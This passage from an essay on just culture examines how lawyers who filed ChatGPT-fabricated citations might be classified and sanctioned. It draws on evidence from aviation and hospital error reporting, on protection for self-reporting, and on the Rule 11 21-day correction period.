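Marx's classes deal with such habits better. In his PSNet interview, he distinguishes a driver who speeds without noticing from a worker who takes shortcuts, such as doing a task from memory. A chart from UMMS, a hospital system in Maryland, matches each class to a response.

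| Class | What the person does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Slips without meaning to | Console the person and change whatever made the slip likely |
| At-risk behaviour | Takes a shortcut without seeing the risk, or thinking it justified | Coach the person and remove the incentive for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline the person |

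The response to an error doesn't depend on how much harm it caused. A nurse who misreads a label is treated the same whether the patient dies or another nurse catches the mistake. This is hard to accept after a death, but an organisation that punishes people only when harm results has no way to respond to the many others who took the same risk without causing harm.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) lists four categories from Marx's 2001 paper: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations. At-risk behaviour later replaced negligence, which matters when comparing just culture with court sanctions, because a lawyer can be negligent through either a bad shortcut or a slip that a careful lawyer would have avoided. Where negligence is enough to violate Rule 11, a judge can therefore fine a lawyer for a slip, while under Marx's scheme the lawyer would be consoled.

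ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* warns that leaders often define the three classes correctly but have disciplinary policies that undermine those definitions. The policy of zero tolerance and immediate dismissal that Anderson had to circulate after *Lifetime Well* has the same fault, because it leaves no room for coaching.

### Classifying the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*

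Manasco imposed the same main penalties on three lawyers: Reeves, who pasted in ChatGPT's citations; Cranford, who signed without checking them; and Lunsford, who skimmed one motion and didn't read the other. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she held responsible only three of the five lawyers who signed, so she did not treat a signature alone as enough to make a lawyer responsible. Marx's classes would probably distinguish among the three more than her penalties did.

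Reeves looks reckless, because he ignored both the firm's warning and a clear rule that would have been easy to follow. Someone could still reasonably call his conduct at-risk, because knowingly breaking a rule is different from knowingly taking a serious risk. He was adding citations for points that real cases supported, so he may have thought the chance of a fake was tiny, though that argument would have been stronger before the firm's warning. If the firm saw his conduct as an at-risk shortcut, it would coach him and look at why the shortcut was tempting.

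Cranford's conduct fits at-risk behaviour. He meant to file the motions without checking his supervisor's citations, so it wasn't a slip, but he didn't know about ChatGPT and was following his group's practice. Whether he passes the substitution test depends on who the substitute is. Another lawyer in that group would probably have done the same, but a careful lawyer from elsewhere, reading the rule that a signature certifies the filing, might have looked up the cases.

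The judges in *Boeta* split over much the same issue. Wiener's reasoning favours Cranford, because the person best placed to know about the problem failed to tell him. Higginson's dissent relied on signs that should have made Boeta suspicious, and Cranford seems to have had fewer of them. But the *Ferguson* judges would probably compare him to a pilot who decides not to look at an instrument. On their view, he made a choice, not an accident, even though his colleagues chose the same.

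Lunsford is the hardest to classify because he had two roles. When he read the motions, he took a shortcut like Cranford's and trusted that Reeves had done the work. As head of the group, he was also responsible for a practice that left nobody to check a partner's additions. Marx told PSNet that managers can control both the system they design around their employees and the choices employees make in it. A judge who focuses on the skimming might coach Lunsford, while one who focuses on his position might think he deserves a heavier penalty than Cranford. The FAA similarly considers a violator's experience and responsibility when setting a penalty.

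According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason a fine and reprimand would not be enough. The warnings are strong evidence against Reeves but much weaker evidence against colleagues who didn't know he had used AI and might have assumed the policy was working.

Her approach has influenced at least one later case. In March 2026, in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell*, the same Alabama court dealt with a lawyer named May who admitted a "lack of diligence" after ChatGPT or another AI tool invented quotations in his filing. The court quoted Manasco's view that fake authorities are a serious threat that requires an equally serious sanction. Under that principle, the penalty depends on how dangerous the error is, whereas Marx would first ask what kind of choice led to it.

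### Who gets to draw the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written a book on just culture, argues that people draw the line between honest and reckless conduct after the event, knowing how it ended, although investigators talk as if they were finding a line that already existed. He thinks debates about the line should start with who has the authority to draw it and what they stand to gain. If a hospital's managers decide, they may find a nurse reckless more readily than admit that they understaffed the ward. Dobbe gives a similar warning about AI, citing research on front-line operators who take the blame for failures in systems they barely control.

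The disagreement over how to classify Boeta's flight supports Dekker. The FAA, an administrative judge, the NTSB and one appeals judge thought his mistake didn't qualify for the waiver, and two appeals judges thought it did, even though they all mostly agreed about what had happened in the cockpit.

American courts are especially open to this objection. A judge who finds a fake citation usually also accuses the lawyer, decides what the lawyer was thinking and chooses the punishment. The lawyer has wasted the judge's time too. Manasco had good reasons for much of what she decided, but someone who had spent years in a busy law firm might have seen Cranford's trust in his supervisor differently. The European regulation spreads authority more widely, since employers must consult staff representatives before writing their just culture rules and employees can complain to an outside body.

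Dekker's alternative is *restorative just culture*, which borrows from restorative justice in criminal law. The people involved ask who was hurt, what those people need and who must meet those needs, instead of which rule someone broke and what they deserve. The person who made the error has to explain it to those it harmed and help repair the damage. Managers may have obligations too, so the process doesn't depend on first sorting the individual into a class.

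For *Johnson v. Dunn*, this would mean starting with Frankie Johnson's lawyers, who had to expose the fake citations. They might want payment for their time and a full explanation. Manasco needed to know whether the firm's other filings were reliable, and she learned this from Butler Snow's audit. Reeves could have explained to the firm's other lawyers how he came to trust the citations. They would probably have learned more from that than from Manasco's order, which they received as part of his punishment.

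The main argument against Dekker's approach is that victims and the public are owed accountability, which a private conversation between colleagues may not provide. A fake citation also harms people who would be hard to include in that conversation. Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* lists the client, who may lose legitimate arguments, and the judges whose names appear on invented opinions. A client who lost a case because of a lawyer's shortcut may reasonably want a public finding that the lawyer did wrong, and future clients may want to know about it before hiring that lawyer.

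Dekker would answer that giving an honest account is a form of accountability, and a more demanding one than paying a fine. That is persuasive when the person tells the truth, but much less so for someone like Schwartz or Sethi, who misled the court when asked to explain. A restorative process needs the facts, and a person who expects no penalty for lying has little reason to disclose embarrassing ones.

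The health care law offers a partial solution because it protects the explanation without hiding the error. A court could similarly keep its public record of a fake citation, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs and punish any lies, while a separate body collected a confidential account of how the mistake happened. The client would still have a remedy. Because the lawyer would still face some punishment, confidentiality would do more to encourage candour about causes than to encourage lawyers to reveal undiscovered errors.

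## Does protection bring in more error reports, and is work safer for it?

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors across eight hospital units. The units whose members rated their manager and their unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected fewer errors where nurses had a good manager and worked well together.

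She thought a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. Suppose staff on one ward make 100 errors a month and report 20% of them, while staff on another make 60 and report half. The records will show 20 errors on the first ward and 30 on the second, so the ward with fewer errors will appear to have 50% more.

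A hospital that starts to protect people who report errors should therefore expect more reports, even if patients are becoming safer. But reports would also rise if staff made more errors and reported the same share of them. We can't rule this out from Edmondson's eight units, since hospitals may put their best managers in charge of the most difficult wards. To judge whether protection works, researchers need to measure whether people report a larger share of errors and, separately, whether they make fewer errors or do less harm.

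### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In August 2001 Denmark brought in a law that required aviation staff to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency, gives the results after two years. Reports of flight incidents had risen by more than 75%. In 2002 the Danish regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 24% of which described air traffic control incidents of a type that nobody had reported to it before.

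The increase seems to have lasted. Staff filed an average of 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a five-year review by the regulator's director of quality and analysis.

It is much less clear how much of the increase came from protection. The same law made it illegal to stay silent, so a controller who didn't trust the promise of confidentiality still had a new reason to report. Both accounts also come from the regulator that ran the system and wanted it to succeed.

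Part of Denmark's increase in reports may have been a recovery from an earlier drop. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and in 1998 the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996. If reports were still at that level when the new law took effect, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 figure.

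The earlier fall in reports is also useful evidence, because the change in 1997 mainly removed confidentiality. Christensen mentions no new penalties. He does say that Denmark's accident investigators stopped passing extra information to the regulator, so some of the missing reports may have been theirs. Still, the fall suggests that people in aviation care about who can read a report as well as whether it can get them fined.

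### A prosecution in the Netherlands

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Dutch prosecutors brought a criminal case against three people working in the control tower. A court found them guilty but didn't punish them.

Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many incident reports after the prosecution began in 2000, according to their agency's account in FlightGlobal. The aviation journalist Moxon gives the same figure, from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe. These are probably one estimate repeated. Eurocontrol's head of safety enhancement said he had not seen a similar fall in the rest of Europe, which makes a general decline in reporting a less likely explanation.

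A graph in Houtman's *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009) shows that the controllers' reports of both serious and less serious incidents dipped in 2001. Houtman, who spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to the air traffic control agency, attributes the dip to the sentencing. But the verdict he cites dates from November 2002, so the prosecution fits the timing better. If the prosecution was the cause, the controllers' colleagues reported less before anyone had been penalized.

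Pilots seem to have reacted differently. Two Dutch airlines had accidents that led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in a prosecution. Houtman asked both airlines whether their pilots had reported fewer incidents afterwards. Both said no, although one added that there might have been an effect too small to see in its figures. Houtman suggests, but didn't test, that alarm may spread faster in a control tower because a controller talks to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot works with one.

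He also interviewed 57 people and collected 35 questionnaires, covering pilots, controllers, police, judges and others. Those who admitted leaving incidents unreported gave shame, inconvenience and fear of punishment as reasons, but seldom mentioned prosecution first. Pilots and controllers did report incidents that flight recorders or air traffic systems could reveal anyway, as the earlier model of self-reporting predicts. This also suggests that the reports most likely to disappear after a prosecution are those about events nobody could otherwise discover.

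### Did the Vaught conviction silence nurses?

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gave a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug in 2017. She reported the error promptly. The hospital fired her, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of two felonies, including criminally negligent homicide. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Fortune (2022) reports that the hospital never told state or federal officials about the error, though the law required it to.

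Nursing leaders predicted that the RaDonda Vaught verdict would make people hide mistakes. KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* quotes Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing and sociology, as saying that everybody agreed it would dampen reporting of errors and near misses. Aiken said this before anyone could have counted the reports.

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at a teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought publicity about medical errors might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Several said they would now be more careful about overriding the controls on medicine cabinets or accepting a doctor's spoken instructions. The nurses thus described both effects under debate, more caution and more concealment.

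Some of the nurses' most telling comments described managers who had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses hadn't reported them. Treatment like that teaches nurses that reporting is risky, even without a famous trial like Vaught's.

The researchers recruited through posters and word of mouth, so nurses whom the case had upset were probably more likely to take part. They also had no interviews from before the trial. They cite a survey taken after an earlier publicised error in Washington State, in which half the nurses who answered thought their employer would hold a mistake against them, and almost a third were hesitant to report one. But nobody had asked those nurses the same questions before the error. This evidence shows that nurses expected reporting to fall after Vaught's conviction, but not whether it did.

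Hospitals keep dated records of incident reports, so a researcher could check whether legal protection increases reporting. Kentucky, for example, gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional harm in 2024. Comparing its hospitals' reports with those in neighbouring states would show whether removing the threat of prosecution led to more reports. The effect might be small, because prosecutions like Vaught's are very rare and the law doesn't stop hospitals from firing staff.

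### Doctors' attitudes during the Bawa-Garba case

British researchers have before-and-after figures for a similar case. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, treated a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, who died in February 2011. In November 2015 a jury found her guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended prison sentence. In 2017 a tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and won an appeal on 25 January 2018 that removed her from the medical register. She got that decision overturned in August.

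*Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021) draws on a survey that began in September 2017 to evaluate a training programme. Of the 474 doctors who answered, some did so before the GMC's victory, others while Bawa-Garba was off the register, and the rest after her successful appeal.

Doctors' trust in their regulator, the GMC, fell sharply. Their confidence that its disciplinary procedures produced fair outcomes dropped by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale during the middle period and was still half a point below its starting level at the end. But their intentions to raise concerns and to reflect on their own practice did not change significantly. Doctors often write these reflections in portfolios, and many feared that a court could use what they wrote against them.

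This is the strongest null result in the research on punishment. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large shift in how worthwhile doctors thought it was to raise a concern. However, the researchers measured doctors' intentions rather than actual reports, and "raising a concern" covers other people's conduct as well as a doctor's own errors. Different doctors also answered in each period, and the researchers had to adjust for the share who had trained in Britain, which fell from 74% in the first period to 38% in the last.

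The biggest problem may be the baseline. Bawa-Garba had been convicted almost two years before the survey began in September 2017, so any doctor the conviction had frightened into silence would already have been silent. The study therefore tests only whether striking her off made things worse, not whether the whole case did.

Other surveys appear to show more damage, but they can't separate the effects of the case from what came before it. A BMJ blog post describes one in which 55% of UK doctors worried that others would unfairly blame them for errors caused by system failings, and 49% said they practised defensively. Medisauskaite and colleagues also asked about defensive practice and found no significant change over time. Many of the 49% may have been practising defensively for years.

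Fear may have changed what doctors write more than whether they write. In *I feel many of my reflections are forced*, a study of trainee family doctors who had qualified abroad, participants still cited the Bawa-Garba case as a reason to be careful in their written reflections. One wrote that "certain reflections should be edited". Another knew that the GMC denied any connection but was afraid anyway.

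*Beyond the report* compared incident reports with interviews in maternity care and found the same kind of gap. In the interviews, staff described discrimination and conflicts with colleagues as important parts of what had gone wrong, but the written reports rarely mentioned them. Someone who only counted reports would treat each of these as a success. These reports suggest that the worry Marx illustrated with his hypothetical mislabelled blood sample was justified.

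### Just culture on paper

For *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety*, Edwards (2018) surveyed American hospitals. Most of the 270 that answered said they had adopted just culture. Edwards compared their answers with federal quality ratings and a standard staff survey on safety. He found no improvement in whether staff thought their hospital responded to errors without punishing people, and no link between adopting just culture and the quality ratings.

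Physician's Weekly reports that just over half of staff felt their mistakes were held against them, and that managers rated their hospital's response to errors about 20% higher than staff did. It also reports that only 25 of the hospitals (9%) counted self-reports among their three main sources of cases for review, and that these hospitals were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture.

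Edwards's study shows that a hospital can announce a just culture policy without convincing the people it is meant to protect. It doesn't show that just culture fails. Nearly every hospital said it had adopted the policy, so Edwards had few others to compare them with, and quality ratings depend on many things besides how managers treat errors. If the law firm that dismissed a clerk over AI use adopted a just culture policy, its remaining clerks would likewise have good reason to wait and see what happened to the next person who made a mistake.

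### How much goes unreported?

The inspector general of the US health department has twice measured how much harm hospitals record. His staff first identified harm to patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm to patients discharged in October 2008.

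Staff reported 14% of the events, a higher share than the 2% to 3% of major errors in Leape's testimony to Congress. They did not report the other 86%. According to hospital administrators, staff did not see 61% of all the events as something they should report. The remaining 25% were events of a kind that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported this time.

Fear of punishment could explain many of the events in the second group, but it doesn't explain most of the first group well, unless staff were claiming ignorance to protect themselves. Even if fear accounted for every event in the 25%, and hospitals removed it completely, their systems would still capture only 39% of the harm.

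HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a later review of patients discharged in October 2018, found that hospitals still missed about half of harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* breaks down the 266 events. Hospitals missed 49%, and the reviewers could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

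Much of the apparent improvement from 14% may have come from systems that don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The second review also counted harm that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance, so the comparison doesn't establish that staff have become more willing to report. Hospitals most often caught the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

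Compulsory reporting doesn't solve the problem by itself. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events to an outside body, and that hospitals reported five. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* looked at one Quebec hospital before and after Canada's Vanessa's Law, which obliges hospitals to report serious drug reactions and device failures. The researchers identified 302 serious events in their sample and found no evidence that anyone had reported any of them to the authorities in either period. The hospital said it had reported 76 others since the law took effect.

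Aviation's figures are less certain. A Eurocontrol manager told FlightGlobal that for every incident an air traffic controller reports, more than ten probably go unreported. That would put the reporting rate below 9%, but he was stating a belief, not a measurement.

### Is fear the main reason people stay silent?

Reviews of the research regularly name fear as a barrier to reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review from 2025, found that a main theme was nurses' fear of discipline, demotion, legal action, job loss and blame from colleagues. Lack of knowledge about reporting was another theme. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a rapid review of England's National Health Service from the same year, describes mental health staff who believed incident reports were mainly for deciding whom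 to blame. In the same review, staff at three ambulance services said that punishment had once put people off reporting, but that they now felt their employers supported them.

The reviews' evidence on this point comes from interviews, focus groups and surveys. These are good for finding out what people worry about, but they can't show how many more reports a hospital would receive if the worry went away. The answer also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

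*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* covers 232 nurses who had failed to report some of their own exposures to patients' blood or other fluids. When they rated a list of reasons, fear of seeming careless or being blamed ranked near the top, with 45% agreeing strongly. But only 12.5% chose it as the single most important reason, slightly fewer than the 13.8% who chose a reporting process that was too long or complicated.

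Those numbers probably understate fear, because the list split it into several items. Some nurses worried more about their next appraisal or contract, and others about colleagues finding out. Even so, a hospital that promised immunity but kept a long form would leave one of the main obstacles in place. When asked what would help, 59% of the nurses chose a no-blame policy, a similar share chose anonymous or confidential reporting, and 55% wanted to hear what their report led to.

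### Do the reports make work safer?

A report can prevent the next error only if someone reads it, works out the cause and changes something. Denmark has a good example of all three steps. Soon after the 2001 law, reports revealed many cases where an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway without permission, known as a *runway incursion*. The regulator ran a broad safety campaign in autumn 2002, aimed at airlines, air traffic controllers, training schools and flying clubs. Its analysts later worked out that the problem mostly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the number of incursions in Danish private aviation:

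| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The number of reported incursions more than doubled in the year after the campaign, probably because pilots had learned to recognise and report them. It then fell by 83% in three years. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would have concluded that the campaign had made flying more dangerous.

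The later fall could mean that private pilots got tired of reporting, but the regulator's average of 3,700 reports a year shows no sign of a general collapse in reporting, so a real improvement seems more likely. The evidence still covers only one kind of incident in one small country, without figures for the number of flights, and the campaign may have contributed more than the legal protection. But the regulator might not have known it needed a campaign if pilots and controllers had not reported incidents.

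In many hospitals, error reports often lead to no change. The second review by the US inspector general had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured harm events. Hospitals investigated 17 of these and made changes after 11. If they treated the other captured events in the same way, they made changes after about 8% of all the harm events in the sample. According to another BMJ blog post, England's health service receives around two million incident reports a year, and 97.5% of them are not examined by anyone outside the organisation that filed them. More reports would do little for patients unless someone had time to read them.

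Studies that directly examine whether work is safer have produced mixed results. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, a systematic review, found six studies of medication errors, four of which linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer errors. This seems to contradict Edmondson, but most of the studies relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, and a nurse who thinks well of her ward may also remember fewer mistakes on it. Two used hospitals' incident records, and only one found fewer errors in units with a better safety culture.

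*Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* describes a hospital that introduced direct reporting of nursing incidents along with a wider programme of improvements. Reports rose from 6.7 to 8.1 per thousand inpatients between 2015–2018 and 2019–2022, while the share describing severe events fell. Both changes would be expected if the programme worked, but also if nurses made just as many severe errors as before and started reporting more of the minor ones. The later period also included the pandemic, which changed who was in hospital and how nurses worked.

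Safety can also improve without more reporting, because new equipment or better procedures can prevent errors even if staff remain just as reluctant to talk about them. Eurocontrol told FlightGlobal that an independent study had found improvements in every area of European air traffic management safety except the reporting and sharing of incidents. The evidence in that account is mostly about how well countries complied with safety requirements, so it doesn't prove that there were fewer dangerous incidents.

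The University of Michigan's hospitals tested a different worry, that admitting errors would lead to a flood of claims. Since 2001 they have told patients about medical errors and offered compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error* (2010) compares the periods before and after the policy was fully in place, using data from 1995 to 2007:

| Monthly average per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After |
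|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The typical claim also took 0.95 years to resolve instead of 1.36, and the hospitals' total liability costs fell by 59%. The researchers don't credit the policy with all of this, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years and they had no comparison group. They conclude only that the hospitals adopted full disclosure without increasing their claims or costs.

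The study didn't count errors or staff reports, so it can't show that care became safer or that doctors became more open. It does suggest that admitting errors can cost an institution less than its lawyers fear. But Michigan's doctors were unusually well protected, because their health system had its own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility on their behalf. A doctor in private practice who made the same admission might have had to face the patient's lawyer alone.

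## Would protected reporting work for lawyers, journalists and academics?

Lawyers, journalists and academics would probably learn a lot about near misses from confidential reporting. They would be less likely to report fake citations they had already filed in court or published, because a scheme could withhold their names but the brief or article would still identify them. Anyone who has filed or published a fabrication also has an obligation to the people it harmed, unlike most pilots who report a mistake.

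| | Pilots | Lawyers | Journalists | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person share the danger? | Yes | No, only the disgrace | No, only the disgrace | No, only the disgrace |
| Is the error on public record? | Rarely | Usually, once filed | Yes, once published | Yes, once published |
| Who else can it harm? | Passengers and crew | Clients, opponents, courts | Readers, people misquoted | Later researchers, scholars falsely cited |
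| How cheap was the check? | Varies | About a minute to see if a case exists | Minutes, if the source is public | About a minute per reference |
| Who could prevent a repeat? | Regulators, airlines, manufacturers | Firms, courts, software companies | Editors, syndicates | Publishers, software companies |

Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards, since a pilot who reports a confusing runway sign may have to land there again next week. A lawyer gains little from telling rival firms how a fake case got into a brief, so lawyers will probably be less eager to report. Still, hospitals receive some reports from nurses, who don't share their patients' danger.

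The public record is a bigger obstacle. NASA can hide which airport a report concerns, but if a bulletin named an invented case, anyone could search for the brief that cited it. A scheme for lawyers would have to leave out the case name, the court and the quotation. Little would be lost, because other lawyers mainly need to know which tool the person used, for what task, and why nobody caught the error. Near misses are easier to protect because there is no public document to match them to.

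*Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a Californian dispute over custody of a dog, shows how much harm a fake citation can do once it is filed in court. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that the appeals court agreed the judge should not have relied on them, but held that Torres had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had drafted the order. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* uses its title to describe how a fake authority gains credibility by passing through real legal documents. A confidential report from either lawyer might have shown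 how the fake cases spread, but Torres needed someone to tell the court that they were fake.

A judge who hears a lawyer admit an error can correct it in that case but can't redesign a chatbot or change how other firms check briefs. Academic publishers are better placed to prevent similar errors, since the same company often receives the report and controls the software that screens later papers.

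### Twenty-one days to withdraw a filing

American lawyers already have something close to a protected correction. A party who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first serve the motion on the opponent and then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the opponent withdraws or properly corrects the filing in that time, the party can't file the motion. The appeals judge Hamilton, in *Robert Riffner v. PNC Bank, National Association*, called this firing "a warning shot". (He is not the Hamilton who wrote with Artigliere.)

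The waiting period dates from 1993. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* (2023) describes the previous version of the rule, from 1983, as so unworkable that the committee responsible for it was considering changes by 1989. Most commentators thought the 1983 version had become a tool of abuse.

The period protects lawyers who correct an error after their opponent has found it, but it doesn't protect self-reports. The lawyer also doesn't have to explain the error. A firm could replace six fake cases with real ones on day 20 without the court or any other firm learning that a chatbot had invented them.

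Rodriguez also argues for abolishing the period for AI fabrications because of its effect on the opponent. In the example of Hal, who withdraws his fake cases in time and then repeats the mistake, his opponent, Hillary, spends time establishing that the citations are fake. Once he withdraws them, she can't seek sanctions or recover the cost of her work, and she has to start again with another warning when he files his next brief. Rodriguez calls the delay a "gag" order on Hillary, who may also have a professional duty to report a lawyer whose conduct raises a substantial question about his honesty.

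Calling the rule a "gag" overstates what it does. Hillary can't file a sanctions motion, but she can still tell the judge in her own brief that Hal's cases don't exist, as Johnson's lawyers did in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Rodriguez acknowledges this option but objects that Hillary would lose her chance to recover her costs. That is a good argument for paying her, but a court could do so without taking away Hal's chance to correct the brief.

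Under Rodriguez's draft amendment, Hillary could file her motion immediately, with a sworn statement describing how she had checked the authorities. Hal could still withdraw the authorities, and the judge could take that into account when choosing a sanction. So Hal would still have some reason to correct the brief, but he would have to rely on the judge's goodwill. The draft is also ambiguous, because its text covers "non-existent legal authorities" while Rodriguez's note on it extends to invented quotations and other false statements of law. A lawyer who attributed a fake quotation to a real judge would not know whether the 21 days still applied.

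The best reason to keep the period is that a private warning can remove a fake case from a dispute quickly and cheaply. Artigliere and Hamilton recommend that lawyers start with a phone call or email and treat sanctions as a last resort. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that after the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner warned Sullivan & Cromwell about its bankruptcy motion, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its work and told the court about errors in other past filings too. If Boies Schiller Flexner had gone straight to a sanctions motion, Sullivan & Cromwell might have defended the one brief instead.

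Private warnings don't always work. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, one defendant's lawyers sent another defendant's lawyer a detailed list of his false citations and asked him to correct them. He did nothing, so they wrote to the judge. He then filed more AI-generated material, and his client lost the case by default. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery dispute, NWSidebar reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers offered to file a correction only if the defendants pursued sanctions. Rodriguez worries about lawyers bargaining with their duty to the court in this way.

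But the rule doesn't protect a lawyer who corrects only some of the errors. In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an employment case in Arizona, the plaintiff's lawyers filed several correction notices. They still had to pay the defendant's fees, because they had not corrected every problem the defendant identified and the judge thought they had "resorted to a blame game". Among other explanations, they said a law clerk had filed an earlier version of the brief by mistake.

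The 21-day period also doesn't restrain a judge who acts unprompted, as the Second Circuit (2003) described it as applying where a party's motion starts the process. Rodriguez explains that the court requires bad faith when a judge starts the process partly because the lawyer has no guaranteed chance to withdraw the filing. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge acting unprompted can't impose a financial penalty unless the judge issued the order to show cause before the parties settled or dropped the claims. A lawyer who learns of a fake case may therefore gain more by settling quickly than by correcting the error.

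Hal can therefore never be sure that correcting a brief will protect him. If he quietly replaces the fakes, the judge may notice and ask why, but explaining everything may prompt the order he was trying to avoid.

Judges could improve the period without abolishing it. The rule already lets a court set a different time limit, so a judge could allow three days to correct citations to non-existent cases, since a lawyer can check whether a case exists in an afternoon. A judge could also protect Hal only if he told the court what was wrong and how it happened, and paid Hillary for her time. The court would then have a record of his first correction and could refuse to protect a second. The period would be less attractive, since Hal could no longer keep his mistake private, but other people could learn from his correction.

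### Should opponents have to report fake citations?

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to read a brief sceptically, and courts increasingly expect them to find any fabrications in it. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The California Court of Appeal fined the lawyer who filed it $10,000, payable to the court. It awarded the other side none of the legal fees it requested, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court's own order.

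Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* presents that silence as the reason for the refusal. But the judges also gave a second reason, which was that the lawyers had asked for all their fees without submitting a declaration of those fees. *Noland* therefore doesn't show that a silent opponent with proper paperwork would have received nothing. A New York judge has since refused fees to a defendant whose lawyers joined a request for sanctions only after others had found the fakes, but Barago notes that this case also lacked evidence of the hours the lawyers had spent.

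Other judges have directly criticised lawyers who said nothing about false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) collects several examples. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's cases, and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense". In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the presiding appeals judge told a lawyer he was "befuddled" that nobody had mentioned several false authorities. The lawyer apologised and promised to check every case from then on. A lawyer for the city said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the issue that affected her client.

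The National Law Review quotes the Seventh Circuit as saying in March 2026 that an opponent's failure to catch fake citations "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". None of these judges punished the silent lawyers. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes that the decisions don't impose a formal duty to audit an opponent, and that Rule 11 probably wouldn't support sanctions unless the silent lawyer repeated the fake citations in a signed response. UIC Law Library similarly says that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but need not investigate every filing. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope".

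The Volokh post describes its author's initial view that lawyers had no reason to check every citation, because many citations support points nobody disputes. Software can search a whole brief, but someone still has to examine each warning and rule out typing errors, and a client has to pay for that time.

Checking an opponent's citations costs more than it seems to because most checks find nothing. Suppose, in line with the figures used earlier, that 18% of briefs have AI-supplied citations and 22% of those briefs contain a fake case. About 4% of all briefs would then contain a fake. If a quick search of 20 citations costs $100, an opponent would spend about $2,500 for each faulty brief found. If the judge orders the offending lawyer to pay for the search in that case, the award covers only about $100 of the $2,500. Checking may still be worthwhile because the client also gains when an opponent's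 argument fails.

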